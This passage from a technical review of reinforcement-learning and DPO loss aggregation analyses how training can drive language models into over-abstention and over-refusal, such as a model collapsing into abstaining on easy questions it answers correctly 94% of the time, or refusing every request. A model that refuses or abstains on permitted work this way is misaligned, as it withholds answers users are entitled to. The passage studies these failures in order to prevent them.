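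The reward itself may have favoured short responses. One term rewarded responses for not contradicting the reference, and another rewarded them for saying only what the reference implied. A vague sentence rarely contradicts anything, and each extra claim in a long response may be one the reference does not support. Mohsin and colleagues recognized that empty, neutral responses could score reasonably well on these two terms, and their full reward also includes a penalty for hedging.

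Their final recipe added three safeguards:

- a length floor, which sets the reward to zero for responses under 60 words;
- a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning;
- a KL coefficient of 0.2, which makes moving away from the starting model more costly.

The training curves for a version with the length floor show stable response lengths and a low KL divergence, so the floor probably did much to prevent the collapse. However, the paper also attributes the collapse to KL coefficients below 0.2 and does not test each safeguard separately. A length floor would be a poor choice for a model that needs to admit ignorance briefly, because a correct 20-token abstention would receive no reward.

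The paper does not state its aggregation rule, but length weighting plausibly contributed to the shrinkage. Under sequence-mean aggregation, a token in a 50-token hedge weighs about five times as much as a token in a 271-token response. If both responses earn the same positive advantage, training favours the hedge even when the reward does not depend on length. Repeating the first version with a constant divisor would show how much of the shrinkage came from the aggregation rule.

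### How a penalty for errors can lead to abstaining on everything

Accurate marking and a sensible penalty are not always enough to prevent a collapse into abstention. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a reward of +1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering with a probability $q$ of being right then earns, on average,

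$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

This is positive when $q$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 0.82, so an ideal decision-maker would answer only when at least 82% sure.

A model trained by gradient steps may not reach that policy. Suppose it answers with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a logit. The gradient of the expected reward is

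$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial v} = p(1-p)\,m(q)$$

When the model almost always does the same thing, which is called saturation, the factor $p(1-p)$ approaches zero, as it does in the choice between refusing and answering.

Developers might expect the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, to pull it back. But the penalty's gradient contains the same factor. If the logit started at $v_0$ and the penalty has coefficient $\beta$, the total push is

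$$p(1-p)\big[m(q) - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

As the model stops answering, the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty fade together.

#### Why easy questions are affected

This does no lasting harm if every question has its own logit. The push is zero when $v = v_0 + m(q)/\beta$, and for a small $\beta$ this value of $v$ has the same sign as $m(q)$. So the model ends up answering questions above the threshold and abstaining on those below it.

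In a real model, however, questions share parameters. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. If a single logit controls whether the model answers both kinds, the combined average is −1.475 and the model learns to abstain on all of them. With a penalty of 1, the averages are +0.8 and −0.6, which combine to +0.1, so the model learns to answer all of them.

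The KL penalty is far too weak to keep the model from abstaining on everything. If the model starts by answering 88% of questions and $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty balances the incentive to abstain only when the probability of answering is about $10^{-63}$. Abstaining on everything would produce a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.12) = 2.12$, which lowers the reward by 0.021, while the abstentions raise it by about 1.3. Hugging Face's TRL library omits the penalty by default, and the *TRL documentation* cites several studies that found it unnecessary.

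Che and colleagues analyse a less crude model, in which a confidence signal partly separates easy questions from hard ones. The signal has a limited range, and all questions share an offset. Losses on hard questions lower this shared offset before the model has learned to rely on the signal enough to protect the easy questions.

The collapse requires three conditions: answering every question must lose points on average, questions must share this kind of limited signal, and abstaining must be an action the model chooses during training. The first condition may be common on difficult material. When AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, launched, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

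A standard reward curve doesn't show the collapse, because the average reward rises as the model answers fewer questions and so makes fewer mistakes. The average starts below zero and approaches it roughly in proportion to $-1/t$ after $t$ steps. Tracking the share of questions answered, separately for easy and hard ones, would reveal the collapse.

#### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions of which 80% were hard for it (15–35% correct) and 20% were easy (at least 90% correct). The first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response immediately.

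On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three repeats. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

In a control run, the hard questions gave no reward signal and everything else, including the KL penalty, stayed the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient of the KL penalty was below $2\times10^{-10}$.

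A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. The model's probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering an easy question was 1.0 and its mean was 0.65, so it still abstained on many questions it could answer.

These runs also provide the best evidence on length weighting, because their aggregation rule is clear. The update sums the token gradients in each response and averages over responses, which is the constant divisor with $L = 1$. Abstention therefore became dominant without any division by response length. No one has tested whether refusals in free-form text become dominant in the same way.

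#### Comparison with the ternary reward

The ternary scheme of Wei and colleagues is the same reward with a penalty of 1, and it produced only moderate abstention. Che and colleagues suggest that always answering may not have lost points on that training data. The CRAG results support this when the model has retrieved documents. In that setting, the model trained with the binary reward answered almost everything, with 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, which is a net gain in points at a penalty of 1.

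Without documents, the same comparison gives 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, so always answering would lose points. The model trained with the ternary reward still answered 55% of these questions. If its training also excluded the documents, the first condition for collapse was met but the collapse did not happen, perhaps because the model could tell easy questions from hard ones well enough.

The run with the rule-based checker fits the theory more closely. When a checker rejects correct answers, it lowers the apparent accuracy and can turn a small average gain into a loss. Che and colleagues found a similar marking error in their own experiment. Their program measured accuracy on hard questions at about 23%, but a manual check of 3,600 answers raised the figure to between 30% and 35%. That was still far too low for answering to produce an average gain with a penalty of 4.5.

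#### Proposed remedies

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help in theory, because the penalty would then average over the starting model's outputs and grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approaches zero. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's outputs, so answers that the model no longer gives have little effect on it.

DAPO replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, but this does not help. It skips groups that contain only abstentions, which makes each update larger but leaves the expected gradient per sampled response unchanged.

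Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. It is scored on correctness and on $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer hides any answer with confidence below a threshold.

The correctness reward has to have a larger weight than the confidence score. If the confidence score were the only reward, a model that is right 30% of the time could get a higher reward by becoming reliably wrong and reporting zero confidence.

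With this method, the share of easy questions that the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% and 94%, respectively. The method used confidence read from the model's internal state, so it still needs testing with confidence that the model states in words.

### Division by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change which questions a model learns to answer. Che and colleagues show this for a model that has almost stopped answering, so that a group of $G$ responses rarely contains more than one answer. If that answer has reward $r$ and the abstentions have reward 0, the group's mean and standard deviation are

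$$\mu = \frac{r}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{|r|\sqrt{G-1}}{G}$$

The advantage of the answer is then

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of the reward cancels. In a group of 16, a correct answer worth +1 has an advantage of +3.87, and a wrong answer worth −4.5 has an advantage of −3.87. A penalty of 100 would give the same result. The average push on answering is proportional to

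$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

so the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of 82%. For a question with a 70% chance of a correct answer, answering loses 0.65 points on average, but training makes it more likely.

When the model answers often, groups contain several answers, and training again pushes the answering rate in the correct direction. For a question with a 70% chance of a correct answer, training therefore lowers the answering rate when answers are common and raises it when they are rare. The rate tends to settle at roughly $1/G$, which depends more on the group size $G$ than on the penalty.

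The evidence for this effect comes from exact calculations and from a classifier with four trainable parameters on top of a frozen language model. In those tests, the push did not depend on the penalty when answers were rare, as the formula predicts. The experiments that trained the full model did not divide by the standard deviation, so they did not test the shift in the threshold.

A penalty of 1 is the exception, because the threshold is already 50%. The ternary reward of Wei and colleagues uses this penalty, so the problem could not appear with it.

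### Combining it with division by length

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of different groups, while dividing by length changes the relative weight of responses within a group. A group whose only answer is wrong has a standard deviation 4.5 times as large as a group whose only answer is right, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty.

Che and colleagues leave length normalization out of their analysis, but the calculation extends to it. Suppose correct answers have $T_c$ tokens and wrong ones $T_w$, and answers are so rare that the weight on abstentions no longer matters. With sequence mean, the model learns to answer when

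$$q > \frac{\lambda' T_c}{\lambda' T_c + T_w}$$

where $\lambda'$ is the penalty that remains after any division by the standard deviation. The table gives the thresholds for a penalty of 4.5 when wrong answers are 1.5 times as long as correct ones.

| Advantage | Constant divisor | Sequence mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.40 |

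Dividing by length moves the threshold because it reduces the weight of long wrong answers. In this example, it has a much smaller effect than dividing by the standard deviation. If correct and wrong answers had the same length, sequence mean would not change the threshold.

Length matters more for the speed of a collapse. By the two-outcome formula, sequence mean would speed up a collapse into abstention and slow the recovery. With 1-token abstentions and 10-token answers, sequence mean gives the decision about nine times as much weight when the model answers 99% of the time as when it answers 1% of the time.

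### From uncertainty to safety training

All four studies deal with truthfulness or agreement, and none trains a model to refuse harmful requests. There also appears to be no published comparison of aggregation rules in safety training that counts false refusals. The argument about penalties still applies to safety training, because a safety reward can have the same structure.

Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns a reward of +1, complying with a harmful one earns −9, and refusing earns 0. If a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones and 85% are harmless, answering earns an average of $0.85 - 1.35 = -0.5$. Training therefore pushes the model to refuse them all, whatever divisor the aggregation rule uses. Better information about which requests are harmful, or a smaller penalty, could reverse this.

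Division by the standard deviation could then weaken the safety penalty. Once the model refused nearly every time, each harmful answer would count as if its penalty were 1, and the average push would become $0.85 - 0.15 = +0.7$ in favour of answering. Raising the penalty from 9 to 50 would not change that push.

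## Short acts inside long responses: reasoning, hedges and clarifying questions

The examples so far have mostly compared a 20-token refusal or abstention with a 2,000-token answer. Reasoning models seldom produce such a pair, because they write a lot before they answer or refuse. A model may reason for 1,500 tokens before it writes "I don't know", include one sentence of doubt in a long answer, or ask a clarifying question in one turn of a long conversation. Each of these acts is short, but sequence mean divides the loss by the length of the whole response.

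### Reasoning before an abstention

Suppose a model reasons for 1,500 tokens and then writes either a 20-token abstention or a 500-token answer. The full responses are 1,520 and 2,000 tokens long, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio would be 100 if the model abstained without reasoning first. The table compares these two abstentions. Its last row uses the earlier example of a model that is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and abstains 10%, with rewards of +1, −1 and 0.

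| | Bare abstention | Abstention after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20 | 1,520 |
| Weight of its tokens relative to an answer's, sequence mean | 100 | 1.3 |
| Its gradient share beside one answer, token mean | 1% | 43% |
| Gradient × 1,000 on the logit for a correct answer, sequence mean | −0.25 | +0.19 |

Equal weights give +0.20 in the last row, so the reasoning removes almost all of the distortion that sequence mean caused in that example.

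The length gap can come back during training. If early reasoning indicates that the model can't answer, the model could stop after 300 tokens of reasoning. Its abstention would then have 320 tokens, and sequence mean would give each of them about six times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token answer.

### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

Reasoning models often detect that a question can't be answered and then answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions that lack a necessary fact, including mathematics problems and medical cases. A language model judged from each reasoning trace whether the reasoning model had detected the gap, and the researchers compared that judgment with the reasoning model's final response.

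They also trained two models with plain GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 for anything else. The table includes a second method, Judge-Then-Solve.

| Model and training | Noticed | Abstained | Abstained, of those that noticed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
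| + plain GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 |
| + Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
| + plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 |
| + Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 |

The untrained models show that a shared advantage doesn't separate useful sentences from harmful ones in the same response. A model may write "the problem doesn't give the height" and then invent a height. The response earns 0, so training punishes the useful sentence along with the invention. If every incomplete question had the first model's starting rates, this would happen in 59% of the responses that contain such a sentence.

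The sentence still gains on average. The mean reward at those rates is 0.186, and responses that mention the gap earn 0.411, so their average advantage is +0.225. Responses that don't mention it have an advantage of −0.186. These figures assume equal weights and are consistent with the rise in mentions of the gap under plain GRPO.

In Judge-Then-Solve, the model starts by checking whether it has the information it needs and writing a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers taught the model this format with 1,091 example responses before reinforcement learning. The reward then added one point for correct format and one for acting in line with the verdict. It was also adjusted by up to 0.1 in either direction for failed responses, favouring shorter ones when the model should have abstained and longer ones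 when it should have found an answer.

Under this reward, a response that calls a question unanswerable but answers it anyway scores roughly one or two points less than a response that calls it answerable and makes up an answer. A model could have avoided this penalty by noticing unanswerable questions less often, but the noticing rates did not fall. Nearly all of the Qwen model's remaining errors are on questions where it never noticed the problem, so giving the abstaining sentence more weight would not fix them.

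The method made the two models abstain more often on answerable questions, at rates of 7.6% and 5.3%, compared with 0.6% and 1.0% after plain GRPO. Without any training, instructing the models to check for missing information first raised justified abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%, about as much as plain GRPO did.

Gu and colleagues give the sequence-mean formula for their loss. At the start of training, each token in a 349-token abstention would have about 7.5 times the weight of a token in a typical 2,606-token response. As in the two-outcome case, dividing by response length could have affected how fast the models learned to abstain on incomplete questions, but not the direction of the change.

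### Credit for one sentence

A sentence of doubt adds little to the length of a long answer. If a 2,000-token answer gains a 15-token sentence, such as "I'm not sure of the exact date", sequence mean lowers the weight of each token in the answer by less than 1%. Under every rule, all tokens in a response have the same coefficient, so the sentence has about 0.7% of the response's total weight, and changing the divisor doesn't change that share.

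Comparing many responses during training can still show whether the sentence helps, but the comparison is noisy. Suppose the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.1, and the rest of the response makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 responses that contain the sentence and 50 that don't, the expected difference in average reward equals its standard error. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, each group needs 200 responses.

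To reduce this noise, a method has to give different parts of a response different advantages. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, do so for mathematics with a method called DASH. It relies on the habit reasoning models have of committing to an answer ("the answer is 12") and then carrying on. A program finds these commitments and checks each one against the known answer. The tokens between one commitment and the next form a segment, and each token's advantage depends on where its segment leads:

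$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A_i|\,d & \text{if the segment ends in a right answer} \\ -|A_i|\,u(t) & \text{if the segment ends in a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

$A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of the whole response. The factor $d$ starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model reconfirms a correct answer, so that training does not reinforce endless checking. The factor $u(t)$ rises from 1 to 3 over the first two-thirds of a wrong segment and then stays at 3.

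Tokens before the first commitment keep the ordinary advantage if the response ends in a right answer. They get a small positive advantage if the model found the right answer but later abandoned it, and zero advantage if it never found the right answer.

Suppose a 2,000-token response with an advantage of −0.5 commits to a wrong answer at token 500, corrects it at token 1,200 and ends on another wrong answer.

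| Tokens | What happens | GRPO advantage | DASH advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Works towards a first answer | −0.5 | about +0.05 |
| 501–1,200 | Corrects the answer | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1,201–2,000 | Abandons the right answer | −0.5 | −0.5, growing to −1.5 |

DASH also gives the whole response partial credit for having found the right answer, and reduces that credit the longer the model continues afterwards.

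Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and averaged its accuracy over four competition-level benchmarks:

| Base method | Without DASH | With DASH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.95% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 59.45% |

Two other models improved more over plain GRPO, by 1.5 and 4.1 points. Results on individual benchmarks were uneven. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised the Nemotron model's AIME 2024 score by 3.1 points but lowered its AIME 2025 score by 2.8.

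The ablations weaken the case that the gain comes from segments. Without the partial credit, the average fell to 54.6%, below plain GRPO, and without the growing penalty $u(t)$ it fell to 55.3%. Partial credit changes the reward for the whole response, so assigning advantages by segment did not beat the baseline on its own.

The version for Dr. GRPO also used different settings, with $u(t)$ fixed at 1 and the credit for right segments halved. The paper's reason is that Dr. GRPO's loss already gives shorter correct responses stronger gradients per token, but that is a property of sequence mean that Dr. GRPO removes.

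The method could discourage honest expressions of doubt if developers applied it without changes. The paper counts phrases such as "wait" and "not sure" as signs of overthinking, and reports 14% fewer of them with DASH than with Dr. GRPO alone. Those phrases came from reasoning about problems with a known answer, where repeated doubt often wastes tokens. In an answer to a factual question, "not sure" may be the most useful part. To credit it, developers would need a different check, such as whether the claim next to it is true.

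#### Choosing single tokens

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided responses more finely. When a response failed, the method penalized only the tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. In a set of failed terminal tasks with the harmful steps marked, 72% of those steps were among the most uncertain fifth of tokens.

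They tested the filter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved mathematics problems using a Python tool. A tool call is a short act within a long response.

| Share of tokens punished in failed responses | Best average accuracy | Tool calls per response, steps 601–700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1% | 0.00 |

Exempting a tenth of the tokens from the penalty helped a little, but concentrating the penalty on a fifth of them almost eliminated tool use. The same filter could be risky for abstention. Gu and colleagues found that their trained model's uncertainty was concentrated around the missing premises, so the filter might penalize the sentences in which a model detects that it can't answer.

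### A clarifying question as one turn

In a conversation, the weight of a clarifying question depends on what the training software treats as one sequence. The software can join all of the model's turns into a single sequence and mask out the user's words, or it can treat each of the model's turns as a separate response.

Suppose a batch consists of two conversations. In one, the model asks a 15-token question, gets a reply and writes a 985-token answer. In the other, it answers immediately with 1,000 tokens.

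| Rule | Weight of a question token relative to a token of the immediate answer | Total weight of the conversation with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean over conversations | 1 | 50% |
| Sequence mean over turns | 67 | 67% |
| Token mean | 1 | 50% |

If the software splits conversations into turns, sequence mean gives a clarifying question the same large per-token weight as a bare refusal. Each extra turn also increases the conversation's total weight. A reward that slightly favours asking could then teach the model to ask questions much earlier in training than it would under token mean, and a reward that disfavours asking could suppress questions just as quickly.

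In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. The game rewards useful questions, but unlike ordinary clarification, it never requires the model to decide whether to ask or answer.

Their method scores each question separately. Before and after each turn, the software reads off the probability $b_t$ that the model assigns to the secret word, which the trainers know. The reward for turn $t$ is

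$$r_t = r_\text{end} + \lambda \max\!\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\Big) + r_\text{penalty}$$

The first term depends on whether the model wins the game, and the last applies a small penalty for each turn and larger ones for repeated or invalid questions. The method then compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn number in 15 other games about the same word. All tokens in a turn share the resulting advantage, which can differ between turns.

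In the paper, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the penalty for each turn is 0.05. A question that raises the probability from 1% to 4% earns a reward of 0.14. If a question raises it by less than a factor of about 1.65, the penalty exceeds the reward, apart from any contribution to winning. A developer could use the same trade-off to discourage unnecessary clarifying questions.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | One advantage per game | Per-turn method |
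|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

These are the shares of games won on words kept out of training. The improvement in the last column reflects both the new reward and the per-turn advantages, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The skill transferred to more practical settings. On a simulated customer-service task, the per-turn models beat those trained with one advantage per game by 5 and 11 points.

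To make the comparison fair, Auzina and colleagues also tuned the aggregation rule and learning rate of the version with one advantage per game:

| Model and learning rate | Sequence mean | Token mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 0.00001 | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| 1.7B, 0.00003 | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| 4B, 0.00001 | 20.2% | 21.1% |
| 4B, 0.00003 | 24.4% | 21.5% |

Sequence mean led by about 3 to 4 points in three of the four comparisons. Token mean led by 0.9 points in the other, which is less than the variation of 1.2 to 1.3 points between repeated tests of one trained model. The results therefore support sequence mean on this task more than they support the idea that the better method depends on model size or learning rate.

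The lengths of the games may explain the lead. A game can end early if the model wins, and otherwise runs to 20 questions. If a win takes 10 questions of similar length, sequence mean gives each of its tokens twice the weight of a token in a loss. The models rarely won at first, and in the two-outcome calculation, extra weight on a rare but better response speeds up learning. Clarifying questions usually make a conversation longer, so sequence mean could slow down learning to ask them.

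### Long trajectories in agent training

An agent's trajectory, meaning everything it writes while working on one task, can vary in length far more than an answer to a single question. Fan and colleagues, whose visual-search agent may call tools up to 35 times, argue that token mean lets a few trajectories dominate each update. By their formula for the effective number of responses, seven trajectories of 2,000 tokens and one of 30,000 count as only 2.1 responses, and the long one has 68% of the weight. They add that a trajectory's length partly reflects failed searches and repeated inspections, which don't justify a larger update.

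This concentration adds noise to the gradient without biasing it, as happens with long answers beside refusals. The noise makes a 20-token decision in one of the other trajectories harder to learn from any single batch.

Hu and colleagues ran a direct test with the same Python tool. They took a checkpoint after 900 steps and trained it for about 150 more steps under each rule.

| | Reward | Average tokens | Tool calls | Responses cut off at the limit |
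|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.430 | 2,573 | 3.87 | 18.8% |
| Sequence mean | 0.477 | 2,518 | 4.01 | 17.2% |
| Token mean | 0.403 | 3,947 | 2.18 | 45.3% |

Token mean made responses much longer and nearly halved the number of tool calls. The paper's explanation is sign-length coupling. Because the baseline in these runs is the mean reward of the whole batch, the token-mean coefficients, including advantages, add up to

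$$\frac{\text{Cov}(R, T)}{\bar T}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ the length. Hard prompts tend to produce long failures, which makes this sum negative. With GRPO's group baseline, only differences in length between responses to the same prompt matter, and the paper expects a smaller imbalance there.

The imbalance is probably only part of the cause. On fresh data, token mean still follows the gradient of expected reward, so it shouldn't lower the reward as it did here. But this run trained the model on responses from its earlier versions, without PPO's clipping. Under those conditions, large, noisy penalties on long, outdated failures could do damage that they would not do in ordinary GRPO.

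Tool calls can also disappear for other reasons. In a separate run with sequence mean, Hu and colleagues trained only on successful responses, and the model stopped calling the tool.

*ARLArena* is the only one of the four studies whose results mostly favour token mean. Wang and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four kinds of agent task and changed only the aggregation rule. The figures are success rates, except for mathematics, where they are the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

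| Task | Token mean | Sequence mean |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.7% | 51.3% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 83.9% | 68.7% |
| AIME, with tools | 50.0% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 30.8% | 21.6% |

The paper concludes that aggregation has a limited effect, which is hard to reconcile with a 22-point difference on AIME. It suggests that sequence mean did worst on mathematics because lengths vary most there.

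The studies may disagree because they define a sequence differently. Wang and colleagues split each trajectory into single turns before the update, while the other three papers average over the whole trajectory. With that split, sequence mean gives a 50-token turn that only calls a tool the same total weight as a 3,000-token turn of reasoning, so each token in the short turn weighs 60 times as much. A trajectory with many turns also counts for more than one with few. Averaging over whole trajectories would avoid both effects. But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and baselines, and the split does not explain why sequence mean did 10 points better on ALFWorld.

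## Length normalization in preference optimization

Many developers train refusals without reinforcement learning. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one as preferred and the other as rejected, and train the model on the pairs directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, the best-known method for this. The DPO loss does not divide by token count, but each response's length still affects how the model learns from the pair.

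### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback: to earn high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The model that best meets this goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_\text{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

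where $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $R(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_\text{ref}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The derivation also assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R_w - R_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the method needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with the margin

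$$\Delta = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_\text{ref}(y_{w,t})} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_\text{ref}(y_{l,t})}\right]$$

Here $w$ marks the preferred response and $l$ the rejected one, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]$$

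Length affects this gradient in two ways. A longer response adds more terms to the sum in the brackets, as it does under a constant divisor. It also has more tokens that can change the margin, which sets the coefficient $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the whole pair. This second effect has no equivalent in reinforcement learning, where the advantage comes from the reward.

The coefficient starts at 0.5 because the model and the reference model are identical before training. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the pair contributes almost nothing.

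### A refusal preferred to a long compliant answer

Suppose the preferred response to a harmful request is a 20-token refusal and the rejected response is a 500-token compliant answer. Lowering the log-probability of each rejected token by 0.02 nats (natural-log units) makes each token about 2% less likely and adds up to 10 nats over the whole answer. To change the margin by the same amount, the log-probability of each refusal token would have to rise by 0.5 nats, making each token about 65% more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, either change raises the margin from 0 to 1 and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

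The loss can therefore fall by more than half without making the refusal more likely. If the drop comes from tokens late in the compliant answer, the refusal rate may not change at all, because the model has only become less likely to continue with that text once it has started to comply.

The log-probability of a refusal also has less room to rise. Most tokens in a stock refusal are easy to predict after the first few, and a token that already has a probability of 0.9 can gain only about 0.1 nats. The log-probability of a rejected token, by contrast, can fall without limit.

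### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sums with averages and dropped the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\text{SimPO} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target that the difference between the two scores has to exceed. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each sum in the DPO margin by the length of its response. Both methods give each refusal token in the example 25 times the weight of a token in the compliant answer, much as sequence mean does in reinforcement learning.

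Averages are much smaller than sums, so these methods need a larger $\beta$. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$ for most of its models. At that setting, lowering each rejected token by 0.02 nats adds only 0.1 to the margin, and raising each refusal token by 0.5 adds 2.5. (The paper also describes ordinary DPO as "inherently length-normalized", which the sums in its loss contradict.)

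As a simple model of how each loss distributes learning, suppose that training changes each token's log-probability in proportion to the token's weight and stops when the margin reaches 1.

| | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Length-normalized DPO, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change per refusal token, in nats | +0.019 | +0.192 |
| Change per compliant token, in nats | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| Change in the whole refusal | +0.4 | +3.8 |
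| Change in the whole compliant answer | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| Refusal's share of the margin | 4% | 96% |

The refusal becomes about 1.5 times as likely under DPO and 47 times as likely under the normalized version. These figures illustrate how the losses differ but don't predict a real model's behavior, because real tokens share parameters and so don't move independently.

### Over-refusal and clarifying questions

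To correct over-refusal, a developer reverses the pair, marking a 500-token helpful answer to a harmless request as preferred over a 20-token refusal. Under DPO, raising the log-probability of each answer token by 0.02 nats moves the margin as far as lowering that of each refusal token by 0.5. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making that answer more likely while still refusing as often as before. Length-normalized DPO instead puts most of the weight on the refusal's tokens, which could lower the refusal rate or could make the model reword its refusals.

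Length normalization also changes how strongly each pair affects the decision to refuse. Let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses, and suppose a single logit controls it, as in the earlier two-outcome example. Each pair's gradient on that logit has magnitude $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,[(1-p)u_r + p\,u_a]$, and the update raises the logit if the refusal is preferred and lowers it if the answer is. Under DPO, $u_r$ and $u_a$ are both 1. Under length normalization, they are 1/20 and 1/500. The table leaves out $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 for both losses.

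| How often the model refuses | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Length-normalized DPO, $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

DPO's push does not fade when the model almost always or almost never refuses, because the dataset supplies both responses whether or not the model would have written them. With length normalization, a model that refuses nearly every harmless request gets only about an eighth of DPO's push towards answering.

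If the preferred response is a 15-token clarifying question and the rejected one is an immediate 500-token answer, the imbalance is slightly larger. Lowering the log-probability of each answer token by 0.02 nats moves the DPO margin as far as raising that of each question token by 0.67. The rejected answer may also be good for one reading of the request, so making all of its tokens less likely could make the model worse at answering users who meant that reading. Length normalization reduces this pressure, but it puts a lot of weight on the wording of one question, and the model could learn to ask it even when the request is clear.

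### Early evidence of length exploitation

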